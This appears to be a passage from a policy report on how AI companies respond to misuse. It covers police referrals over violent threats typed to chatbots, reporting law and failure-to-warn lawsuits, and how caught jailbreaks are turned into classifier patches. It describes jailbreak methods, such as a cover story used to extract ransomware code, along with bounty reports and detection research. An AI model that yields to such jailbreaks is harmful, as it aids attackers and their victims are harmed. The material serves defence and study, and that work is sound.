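British Columbia's lawsuit claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). At least 225 days passed between the ban and the shooting, so there was time for a call. Officers could then have spoken to the user and her family, checked whether she had access to guns and looked for other evidence of a plan.

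It is much harder to say whether a referral would have stopped her, because that depends on how much the June conversations revealed, what the police already knew about the household and what powers they had to act. Someone who has committed no obvious crime can tell an officer that it was all fiction, and the officer may have to leave. She may also have formed her plan after June, in which case an early visit might have found nothing. OpenAI has said it would now make the referral, which shows that its threshold has changed, but not that a referral would have stopped her.

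The decision looks easier now than it was at the time, because everyone knows which account belonged to the killer. A fair evaluator would take all the accounts that seemed equally worrying in June 2025 and count how many of their owners later hurt anyone. If there were 100 such accounts, OpenAI would have had to refer all of them to have a chance of stopping this attack. Many people would still think 100 police inquiries were justified.

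The requirement that a plan be imminent was poorly suited to late detection. Police have the most time to interrupt an attack that is still months away, but a reviewer is least likely to call it imminent, so the requirement can lead a company to wait until much of that time has gone. There are good reasons for the requirement, since distant plans are often idle and the law gives companies more freedom to disclose conversations in an emergency.

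OpenAI may also have had a second chance to report the user. O'Leary says that experts helped the company refine its criteria "several months" before the letter. If the looser criteria were in use before 10 February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned for violence. Any company that loosens its criteria should recheck banned accounts in this way, as long as it still has the conversations.

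Establishing the user's identity when OpenAI closed her first account might also have helped. OpenAI found her second account once it knew whom to look for, which suggests that the account held some identifying details. With her name, OpenAI could have searched for new accounts every few weeks.

### Three arrests in 2026

The referral with the clearest legal outcome concerns a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida. After his girlfriend left him in March 2026, he began talking to ChatGPT about the breakup. Over two months, his messages turned into threats to rape and kill her. He wrote that he would wait for her with flowers in the car park of her gym and, if she refused to take him back, shoot her and then himself. ChatGPT's safety system flagged the conversations, and OpenAI's reviewers then reported him to the FBI.

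The FBI passed the messages to the Palm Beach County sheriff's office about six days before his arrest on 29 May, according to 爱范儿's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026), which draws on the Palm Beach Post. Officers checked that the woman was safe and compared the messages with texts he had sent her, many of which she had saved as screenshots. He had kept contacting her through temporary numbers after she tried to block him.

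On 13 August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and making written threats to kill. The judge gave him eight years' probation, the first two with an ankle monitor, and withheld a formal conviction. He may not contact the woman or own a gun. His lawyer said he had no criminal record and had not actually had a gun.

This referral probably made the woman safer, although much of the evidence was already on her phone. The guilty plea establishes that he stalked and threatened her, but not that he would have killed her.

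The case of the Brazilian farmer accused of planning to kill his son and attack police officers is much less settled. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that police held him for 54 days and that he went home on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. If he is innocent, as he maintains, the referral led to him being detained and separated from his son over crimes he was not planning.

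Anthropic made the third referral. A woman in Florida allegedly told Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, a human review team read them, and the company told the police. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that deputies arrested her at home without incident and that prosecutors filed a felony charge on 30 September. She told authorities she uses AI like a "diary". The court may have to decide whether words typed to a chatbot, with no intended human reader, count as a threat.

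| Case | Messages | Local police informed | Arrest | Latest reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida man | March to May | About 23 May | 29 May | Guilty plea, eight years' probation |
| Brazilian farmer | Almost two months | 16 June | 19 June | Released after 54 days, denies guilt |
| Florida woman | 26 and 27 September | | By 30 September | Charged, arraignment set for 2 November |

In the third case, the whole process took four days or less. In the other two, local police acted within a week of hearing about the threats, so most of the time passed before that, while the user was still writing, the company was reviewing or the report was on its way. To tell these delays apart, an evaluator would need the date of the first message that met the company's criteria and the date the company sent its report.

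The Florida man wrote that he would kill his former girlfriend "by the end of this month". Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* dates his threats to March. If he set the deadline then, it had passed almost two months before the arrest, and she was safe only because he hadn't kept to it. If he set it in May, the police arrested him two days before the deadline.

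### Deciding whether to refer someone

Reviewers look for evidence of intent, a target, the means and a time. The Florida man supplied all four. The Florida woman's alleged messages mentioned a target and a gun but no date. In Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI saw violent scenarios but didn't think they amounted to a plan about to be carried out.

A checklist of this kind cannot settle a case, because a novelist may give a character a victim, a weapon and a deadline, and a careful attacker may not mention any of them. OpenAI therefore no longer requires users to have mentioned every element. It assesses the overall risk in the most serious cases against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. They can consider whether the person has moved from anger to practical questions, or whether a story has begun to include real names and places.

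With more flexible criteria, reviewers will report more attackers but also many more people who would never have hurt anyone. Suppose reviewers closely examine 10,000 accounts in a year, and 20 of the users will go on to attack someone. The table compares a strict rule, which requires all four elements, with a flexible one, assuming that the police stop half of the attackers they hear about.

| Rule | Referrals | Future attackers | Other people | Attacks prevented |
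|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 200 | 8 | 192 | 4 |
| Flexible | 2,000 | 16 | 1,984 | 8 |

The flexible rule prevents four more attacks but sends the police to 1,792 more people who weren't going to attack anyone, or 448 for each extra attack prevented. Those extra visits might well be worth it if officers only had a quiet conversation with each person, but they would be much harder to justify if officers broke down doors or held people for weeks. The right threshold therefore depends on how the police are likely to respond, which an AI company can't control and may not know.

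The company must also decide what to send. In the Florida case, the file contained only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). The Brazilian farmer's lawyer complains that the evidence against his client also lacks the model's replies. Without them, an investigator can't tell whether the user was continuing a story that the model had started. The replies may also show that the model encouraged the user, which the company might prefer not to disclose. A good referral would include both sides of the relevant exchanges and leave out unrelated conversations about the user's health or marriage.

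The report then has to reach officers who can act. The report about the Florida man went from OpenAI to the FBI and on to a county sheriff. The one about the farmer went to the FBI, Brazil's Ministry of Justice and then the state police. Each extra office can add a delay, and someone has to translate the messages and explain why they are alarming. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police forces.

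Direct contact between a company and the local police would be dangerous in some countries. A government may describe a peaceful opponent as a terrorist, and a company that automatically refers threats to the police could help it find that person. Even in a democracy, the address on an account may be out of date, or someone may have used a stolen login, so the company should tell the police how confident it is that the account holder wrote the messages.

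Some cases may call for a less drastic step than calling the police. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*. A parent can lock away a gun or call a doctor the same evening. But a teenager can use an unlinked account, and some teenagers are afraid of their parents.

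### What the law requires

United States federal privacy law allows but doesn't require a provider to disclose conversations if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury (de Mello Barreto, 2025, *Balancing Safety and Privacy*). Companies can also rely on the consent users give by accepting a privacy policy, although the legal force of that consent is often questionable. Anthropic's policy lets it share data when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property, even if the harm isn't imminent.

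The main federal statute, the Stored Communications Act, may not cover chatbots. OpenAI cited it as a reason to keep the Tumbler Ridge conversations sealed, but on 3 December 2026, US District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If courts decide that it doesn't, companies will have more freedom to report users who pose no immediate danger, and users will have less protection against careless disclosure.

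Child sexual abuse material is the main exception to this voluntary system. Online providers don't have to look for it, but they must report any they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the CyberTipline and passes reports to the police. This distinction has helped the law survive constitutional challenges, because the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not a company's own searches of its service. A law that forced AI companies to search every conversation for violent plans would be much more vulnerable to such challenges, and defendants might try to have whatever the search found excluded from evidence.

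De Mello Barreto points out a weakness in requiring companies to report what they find without requiring them to search. A company may decide to look less carefully, or move to a design in which it can't see conversations at all. Zero data retention already makes this possible for some business customers.

The European Union has a broader reporting duty under Article 18 of its Digital Services Act, which applies to hosting services, those that store information for their users. A provider that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly tell the authorities in the country concerned. The duty covers likely crimes as well as those already under way, even if the danger isn't immediate. A provider that can't identify the country may inform Europol, the EU's police agency, instead. As in the American law on child abuse material, providers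 have no general obligation to monitor their users.

Lawyers can still argue about whether a chatbot is a hosting service, since the user supplies only half of the conversation. OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the Act, which suggests it accepts that the Act covers at least some of its services. If Article 18 applies to ChatGPT, then in Europe OpenAI might have to report an account like the one in Tumbler Ridge even if reviewers saw no imminent plan.

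| Rule | When it applies | Is a report compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| US emergency disclosure | Immediate danger of death or serious injury | No |
| US child abuse law | The provider finds abuse material | Yes |
| EU Article 18 | Suspected crime threatening life or safety, including a likely future one | Yes, for hosting services |
| OpenAI's policy | Imminent and credible risk to others | No, but OpenAI says it reports these cases |

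In Canada, federal ministers responded to the shooting by summoning OpenAI to a meeting in late February. Besides the police contacts, the company promised to keep strengthening its referral criteria, get better at recognising banned users who return and direct people in distress to local help. It also agreed to reassess the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence. These commitments are voluntary, but British Columbia is asking the courts for damages and an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

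### Lawsuits over failure to warn

The province filed its lawsuit in San Francisco on 21 September, after survivors and relatives of the victims had already sued. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports 37 claims. The victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter.

In a motion to dismiss, OpenAI argues that it had no legal duty to tell the police. It filed the motion weeks before the text became public on 7 December, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). The company says it doesn't have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. It has also argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where most of the witnesses and records are.

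The psychotherapist's duty comes from a 1970s California case. A patient told a therapist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he planned to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the police but not Tarasoff, and the patient killed her. The California Supreme Court ruled that therapists in this position must take reasonable steps to protect the person in danger, even if that means breaking confidentiality.

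OpenAI has a fair point that its position differs from a therapist's. A therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge threats, while an AI company has never met its hundreds of millions of users. The June conversations also may not have named a victim. But once the company's staff have read a user's messages and made a decision about the danger, it is no longer a passive carrier of conversations. British Columbia argues in its lawsuit that OpenAI "assumed the risk" of what followed by staying silent.

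If courts accept that argument, they will have to consider the incentives they create for companies. A company liable only for threats its staff have read could protect itself by reading fewer of them. If it were liable for every missed attack but never for a mistaken report, it would refer almost everyone to the police, much as banks file suspicious activity reports to protect themselves. A narrower duty might require companies to set up a reasonable review process and follow it, without making them liable for every attack the process fails to predict.

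The Tarasoff case also shows that telling the police may not be enough. In Florida, officers visited the woman the analyst had threatened, which gave her a chance to protect herself. An AI company usually can't warn a likely victim effectively, because it may have only a first name and no way to reach the person. It should at least tell the police everything it knows about the likely victim.

OpenAI faces similar claims over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A widow who says ChatGPT helped plan the attack has replied that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Her claim is partly about what the model said, so even a ruling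 in her favor might not establish a duty to report users.

People in danger can also go to court themselves. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats against her. A California judge ordered the company to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). A lawsuit is much slower than a referral and depends on the victim knowing about the danger, but a judge hears the evidence.

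### How many reports the police can use

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day. It has hundreds of millions of users, so that is roughly one referral per million users, or fewer. The company says these referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. As Rijo points out, it has not said which countries or agencies received them, how many led to arrests, or how the total compares with earlier quarters.

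OpenAI supports its claim with links to news reports on the case of the Brazilian farmer, who denies guilt, and a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach. Even if both referrals prevented an attack, they would be weak evidence about the others. Cases that end in an arrest are also far more likely to reach the news than those in which police visit someone and find no threat.

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. To be useful, the report should include how many cases reviewers considered for referral, how long each stage took, what the police found and how many people they quickly cleared. Police forces don't always tell a company what happened, so OpenAI may need to ask as a routine part of each referral.

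Child-safety reports are far more numerous. OpenAI sent 126,597 to the CyberTipline in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. The figure doesn't show how many helped the police find a child or an offender.

Research on the CyberTipline suggests that the quality of reports matters as much as their number. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford interviewed police and staff at platforms and NCMEC for *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024). They found that officers were overwhelmed, and that the larger problem was deciding which reports to investigate first. Two reports might each describe a person uploading one illegal image, and an officer could not tell from them which would lead nowhere and which would lead to someone who was abusing a child. Many platforms left out information that would have helped.

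Suppose a police unit receives 100 reports a week and has time to investigate ten. Two of them involve a child who is in danger now. If the unit chooses at random, it has an 81% chance of missing both. If companies send twice as many reports without finding any more children in danger, the chance rises to 90%. If the original 100 reports contain enough detail for the unit to narrow its choice to 20 that include both urgent ones, the chance of missing both falls to 24%.

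Threats of violence are harder to sort than abuse images. An illegal image is usually evidence of a crime in itself, but a violent sentence may be a joke, a story or a symptom of illness. Police can probably handle two referrals of violent threats a day, spread across many countries. If new laws or lawsuits pushed the number towards that of child-safety reports, an urgent warning could wait for days behind thousands of weak ones. A single organisation, NCMEC, receives and sorts child-safety reports for police, and reports of violent threats would need something similar.

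### The risks of reporting more people

The strongest reason to lower the threshold is that a missed attack can't be undone, while a mistaken inquiry usually can. An officer who visits an innocent person can apologise and leave. The families in Tumbler Ridge would understandably think the privacy of a few hundred people with violent fantasies matters little compared with eight lives.

A police visit to someone who isn't dangerous can end in a death, because the person may be frightened, confused or armed, and the officers may arrive expecting a killer. In the earlier example, the flexible rule led to four fewer attacks but 1,792 extra visits to people who weren't dangerous. If one in 10,000 of those visits ended in a death, the expected number of deaths would be about 0.2. If one in 500 did, it would be almost four, although a single school attack can kill more people than that. Police can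 reduce the risk by sending officers trained in mental health crises, and the company can help by reporting signs of illness and making clear that a threat is unconfirmed.

Someone could also use the system to get another person reported to the police. A jealous partner with access to that person's account, for example, could type a few threats. A company should therefore check for an unfamiliar device or a sudden change in writing style before it makes a referral, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

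People in crisis have the most to lose if they stop talking. Many use chatbots to express thoughts they are ashamed to tell anyone they know, and the article in 爱范儿 argues that they may censor the feelings they most need to deal with. Therapy has the same problem, since patients are less honest if they expect their therapist to call the police. The concern is plausible, but we would need data to know how many people would stay silent, and therapy continues despite therapists' duty to protect.

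OpenAI tries to limit this harm by treating danger to oneself differently from danger to others. To protect users' privacy, it currently doesn't report suicidal users to the police and directs them to crisis lines instead. But the two kinds of danger can be hard to tell apart. The Florida analyst wrote about killing his former girlfriend and then himself, and the Tumbler Ridge shooter had told ChatGPT that she was struggling with her mental health. A reviewer who sees only despair in such messages may miss the danger to someone else.

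Fear of referral can also make detection worse. The Florida sheriff warned AI users that they are "never truly anonymous". Some will respond by moving to a downloadable model, where nobody will notice a threat or suggest a crisis line. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) makes a similar point about the number of chatbots now available. The people who move may include would-be attackers and people who just want privacy, so a fall in alarming conversations wouldn't necessarily mean fewer people were planning violence.

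Keeping the policy secret would be a poor solution because users can't consent to a rule they don't know about. The woman who treated Claude as a diary may not have realised that anyone could read it. When someone first writes about hurting another person, a company could explain in plain language that reviewers may read the conversation and contact the police if they think a life is at risk. Some dangerous people would then say less, but others would have a reason to stop and think, and people who only needed to talk would know when the police might be contacted.

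Companies could make mistakes easier to correct by telling people they were referred to the police, once doing so would no longer endanger anyone or damage an investigation. Someone the police never contact may not learn that a company reported them, so they can't challenge a record that might affect a later visa application or traffic stop. An independent reviewer could also examine a sample of referrals and a sample of cases the company decided not to refer. The unreferred cases matter just as much, because they would have included the account that OpenAI closed in June 2025.

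## Using a caught attack to block the next one

A ban or a referral deals with one user, but that user's method of getting past the safeguards may already be on a forum. If the company can work out why the safeguards failed, it can block the method for everyone else, including people it will never identify.

### From one case to a patch

Suppose an investigator finds that a user got ransomware code by hiding the request behind a cover story. The investigator first saves the whole conversation, the model version and each classifier's score before the company would normally delete them. With zero data retention there is nothing to save, and if the customer holds the content, the company would have to ask the customer for the example.

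The investigator then has to separate the cover story from the request. If a classifier is trained to block only ransomware, attackers could still use the cover story to get spyware. A classifier that matches only the exact wording would stop only people who copied it. The company can find out how widely the cover story works by trying it with other harmful requests on a test copy of the model.

Next, a language model writes hundreds of variations on the attack. The company adds them to the classifier's training data along with many harmless requests, retrains it, and tests it on examples it has not seen. The company can also run the new classifier silently on real traffic and count how many ordinary conversations it would have blocked. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports such a test, in which the new system flagged 0.05% of traffic and an earlier one flagged 0.38%.

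After deploying the patch, the company can run the same classifier over stored conversations to find people who used the method earlier. It can then ban those users or warn their targets. The search may also turn up a variation that the patch would miss, which gives the company another example to learn from.

### Learning from a single example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of this approach in *Rapid Response*. New defences against jailbreaks had often failed within hours of release, so they asked how well a company could block a whole class of attacks after seeing only a few examples. They assumed the company could recognise a harmful answer only after sending it, as in late detection.

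Peng and colleagues' benchmark uses six published attack strategies. It gives a defence one or more successful examples of each, then tests it on new attacks of the same kind and on altered versions that imitate an attacker adapting to the patch. It also tests the defence on harmless questions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers tried five defences on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each with a classifier screening the prompts. To give the defences more examples, another model wrote 1,000 variations for each strategy.

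| Defence | How it works | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Learns from the examples and their variations | Best on both familiar and altered attacks |
| Text patterns | A model writes filters that match the attacks' wording | Strong on familiar attacks, much weaker on altered ones |
| Similarity classifier | Sorts prompts using numerical summaries of their content | Also lost much of its effect on altered attacks |
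| Examples for the existing classifier | Shows it the five most similar known attacks | Held up better on altered attacks than the two above |
| Protective prompt | Adds text to the user's prompt to neutralise the attack | Sometimes did better on altered attacks, but gained little from extra variations |

After one example of each strategy, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% and of altered ones by 93.6%. Most defences improved further with more examples. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average when the classifier trained on the original examples alone, compared with about 1.3% with all the generated variations.

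A persistent attacker could still succeed after a 93.6% reduction. If an altered attack worked half the time before the patch, it would work 3.2% of the time afterwards, and 20 independent attempts would have a 48% chance of at least one success. But those attempts would produce a long run of blocked requests that a monitor could detect.

The word "rapid" refers to how few examples the defences needed. Peng and colleagues did not measure how long a company takes to notice an attack, check a fix and deploy it. The harmless questions were also fairly easy, because filters had already removed inappropriate material and the classifier had trained on similar questions, so a virologist or a security tester would probably get more false refusals than the benchmark suggests.

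### Keeping a classifier up to date

Even a good classifier gets worse as attackers change their methods. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

They then retrained the detector every week, using its own verdicts on the latest requests as the correct answers. This cut the share of jailbreaks the detector missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%, while it flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. Retraining on labels from people did no better, so a company may be able to keep up with gradual change using little staff time.

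Self-training can reinforce the detector's errors, because when it misses an attack, it labels the attack harmless and then trains on that label. This did little damage in the main test because attack methods changed slowly and the detector started with a month of human labels. When it started with only one week of labels, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8% when people labelled each week's data, with both versions allowed to flag 0.3% of harmless requests. Against two kinds of automatically generated attack that it had never seen, the detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that drew harmful answers.

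Piet and colleagues built a second system to detect unfamiliar attacks. When an answer looks harmful, the system replaces the user's request with ten other harmful requests, one at a time, keeping the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the model's answers cover at least five different kinds of harm, the system treats the prompt as a jailbreak. It caught 51% and 79% of the unfamiliar attacks. It also flagged 1% of harmless requests, which is too many for automatic blocking. Analysts could still use the system to find new attack methods and add them to the classifier's training data.

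The 2023 jailbreaks were mostly single prompts that people had shared online, and the study assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. An intrusion that a spy spreads over hundreds of agent steps may be much harder to learn from.

### Patching a deployed model

Anthropic adopted the method tested by Peng and colleagues, some of whom worked there. Its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes using generated variations of caught attacks to strengthen Claude Opus 4's classifiers, which at first covered only biological weapons. How quickly Anthropic fixes a jailbreak depends on how widely known the jailbreak is, how much of the model's ability it preserves, what the fix requires and how much the fix would disrupt other users.

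The June 2026 patch to Claude Fable 5 shows how hard it is to measure patching time. Anthropic announced the new classifier 18 days after the US government restricted the model because of the Amazon researchers' report. That is well within the month that Clymer and colleagues assumed in their example safety case, but the count starts at the government's order rather than Amazon's discovery, and Anthropic had taken the model offline for everyone in the meantime.

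Taking a model offline is the quickest way to stop a jailbreak, but it also cuts off every legitimate user. In this case, that loss of access probably outweighed the benefit. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and that even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the one piece of demonstration code in the report. Anthropic later published a draft 0-to-4 severity scale, on which a jailbreak scores 0 if it gives attackers no more capability than existing tools, regardless of its other features. The company has an interest in describing a bypass of its own model as minor, but anyone with the report and access to the weaker models could check the comparison.

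For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

### What a faster patch is worth

Suppose that 100 people would use a jailbreak over 30 days, at an even rate, and that each would attack one victim. By day 3, about 10 of them have used it, so a patch that day protects about 90 victims. A patch on day 20 protects about 33. Both figures assume that the patch covers every variation people try. More generally:

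victims protected = 100 × (1 − patch day ÷ 30) × share of later attempts blocked

| Patch takes effect | Blocks all later attempts | Blocks 80% | Blocks one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | 90 | 72 | 30 |
| Day 10 | 67 | 53 | 22 |
| Day 20 | 33 | 27 | 11 |

A narrow patch on day 3 protects fewer victims than a complete one on day 20, but the company can also use both. If a narrow patch blocks a third of attempts from day 3 and a complete one blocks all of them from day 10, the company protects 74 victims, seven more than if it had waited for the complete patch.

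The days in the table run from the first misuse, so a day's delay in detecting the attack does as much harm as a day's delay in fixing it. A company that takes ten days to notice a jailbreak and ten more to fix it protects only 33 of the 100 victims, even though it can say that it patches within ten days.

Jailbreaks rarely spread evenly. If the total number of users doubled every five days and reached 100 on day 30, only 25 would have used the method by day 20, and a patch that day would still block the other 75. But if a popular post attracted 80 of those 100 users in the first three days, a patch on day 3 would block only 20. A company should therefore treat a public jailbreak as more urgent than an equally powerful one that only its discoverer knows.

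Searching old conversations can help find people who used the method before the patch. If a company that keeps 30 days of logs discovers the method on day 20, it can look for all 67 people who have used it by then. If it doesn't discover the method until day 45, its logs go back only to day 15, and about half of the 100 users no longer appear in them.

### Paying people to report jailbreaks

It is best if a jailbreak is discovered by someone who doesn't want to use it, so companies pay bounties to people who report weaknesses. In spring 2025, Anthropic ran an invitation-only programme that paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and then moved the participants on to testing Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic calculates that the top reward comes to $520 an hour if a skilled tester needs about 50 hours to find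 a good jailbreak. In July 2026, OpenAI made its temporary biology programme permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (*Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026).

A bounty can also show how well later review works. Anthropic planned to run its monitoring classifiers on the participants' conversations to see whether they detected people getting past the safeguards. Participants have a reason to report every success, so the company can count the ones its classifiers missed.

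In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object that OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks require confidentiality agreements that can last indefinitely, even after the jailbreak has been fixed. It is unclear whether a participant may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. The companies also grade the reports themselves, using criteria that participants can't see.

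Most other companies offer no such programme. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. SpaceXAI sent only an automated reply. The company could find many such weaknesses without outside help, since Timm and colleagues later found them by random search using few resources.

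Barton-Cooper and Gleave's main proposal is an independent body that would receive reports, grade them, alert every affected company at once and later publish how long each took to fix the problem. Both work for organisations involved in AI safety research, and Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, so they would benefit from better access. The proposal is still sensible. A similar body has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. Security teams already exchange technical indicators, and a jailbreak that works on several models is at least as useful to share.

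Anthropic now has a more open programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can report one without signing a confidentiality agreement, and researchers can also share their findings with other companies. The programme pays nothing, so a researcher who has spent weeks on a jailbreak may be tempted to sell it instead.

### What 832 banned accounts showed

A company can also study many cases together to learn which behaviour its classifiers should look for. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that automated safeguards and human investigators had found, and that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned other accounts for cyber misuse too, but the researchers chose the ones with enough detail to analyse.

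They summarised what each account had done and matched the actions to techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the user appeared to be, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have. They added these parts instead of multiplying them, so that someone who had built working malware would score highly even if nobody had identified a victim.

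The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The most common activity was writing malware, which 560 accounts used Claude for. Only 54 accounts used it for lateral movement (moving between machines inside a victim's network), but their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The number of techniques an account used did not reliably indicate its risk. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign got the maximum score with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more.

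As a result, Anthropic extended its classifiers, and the probes that read a model's activations, to cover techniques associated with high scores. It is also developing ways to recognise agents that carry out many stages of an attack without human direction. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the findings helped shape the live safeguards that block activities such as malware development and mass data theft on its most capable models.

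The rise from 33% to 56% may overstate how much more dangerous misusers became. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk people misuse Claude in each half of the year. In the first half, Anthropic catches 20% of both groups, so a third of the people it catches are higher-risk. In the second half, it still catches 20% of the low-risk group but has learned to catch 51% of the higher-risk group. The higher-risk share of the people it catches rises to 56%, although nobody has changed their behaviour.

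Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. But to explain all of it, detection of higher-risk users would have had to improve about two and a half times as much as detection of other users. That is a large difference for six months, so some of the increase is probably real. The choice of accounts could also have affected the result, since someone who spends days inside a victim's network leaves more detail to analyse than someone who asks for one script. That choice also means the sample can't be used to tell whether the total number of misusers grew.

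Training a classifier on accounts already caught can make the sample of caught accounts more biased, because the classifier gets better at finding similar people and next year's sample contains more of them. Bounty reports, tips from victims and checks of unflagged conversations are valuable partly because they can reveal misuse that looks different.

### What patches cost and where they fail

A patch applies to everyone who uses the model, so it can also block harmless requests. Suppose users make 10 million harmless coding requests a day and a patch wrongly blocks an extra 0.1% of them. In the earlier example, a patch on day 3 would block 270,000 harmless requests by day 30 to protect 90 victims, or 3,000 for each victim. Blocking that many is easily worth it if the victims are hospitals facing ransomware, but not if the jailbreak only helps people write slightly better spam.

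Undoing the damage to legitimate users can take longer than the original fix. To loosen Fable 5's block on biology, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts, producing new training data and retesting. Its August update cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional drug development. Anthropic also intends to block much of penetration testers' ordinary work until it can better confirm who they are.

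A patch comes too late to stop the first person who uses a jailbreak, so Peng and colleagues recommend rapid response mainly for misuse in which each failure does limited harm. If one of the ten people who used the method before day 3 released a dangerous pathogen, stopping the other 90 would not make up for it. If people first try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as making the model swear, the company may notice and patch it before anyone uses it for a weapon. But the company can't count on this, because a serious attacker may take care not to reveal the method early.

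Attackers also respond to patches. The Russian group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware could also use agents to search for new jailbreaks. Fable 5 notifies users when it has blocked a request, which is fair to honest users but also lets an attacker see which attempts have failed.

A patch lasts longer when the next jailbreak is harder to find. The four people who beat Anthropic's public challenge took an average of 50 hours. At that rate, someone working eight hours a day would need about six days to find each new jailbreak. If Anthropic took ten days to detect and patch each one, the attacker would have a working jailbreak about 62% of the time. Cutting the delay to two days would reduce that to 24%. If stronger live blocking raised the time needed to 500 hours, the attacker would have a working jailbreak only about 14% of the time, even with the ten-day delay.

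## Whether the prospect of being caught deters misuse

Bans, warnings, referrals and patches all respond to someone who has already misused a model. Someone who is deterred from asking gets no harmful answer, so deterrence could also prevent thefts that take only minutes, which late detection would otherwise be too late to stop.

### How a threat changes a decision

*Deterrence*, Nagin's review of the research on crime, traces deterrence theory to the Enlightenment writers Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham. In that theory, a person weighs the gain from a crime against the certainty, severity and speed of the punishment. Most modern versions leave out speed because it is hard to measure and its effect is unclear even in theory. People would generally rather pay a fine later, but some people facing prison would rather serve their sentence sooner.

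In the simplest version, a person commits the crime if:

gain > perceived chance of punishment × cost of punishment

Suppose that a fraudster could steal £5,000 using a hosted model or £3,000 using a weaker downloadable one, and that being arrested would be as bad for them as losing £50,000.

| Option | Takings | Perceived chance of arrest | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, light monitoring | £5,000 | 5% | £2,500 |
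| Hosted model, heavy monitoring | £5,000 | 15% | −£2,500 |
| Downloadable model | £3,000 | 2% | £2,000 |

If the hosted model were the only option, the fraudster would give up once the chance of arrest passed 10%. With the downloadable model available, they switch to it at 6%, and further monitoring has no effect on them. The switch still reduces victims' losses from £5,000 to £3,000. If the downloadable model were just as good, the fraudster would use it from the start, and monitoring the hosted model would deter nobody.

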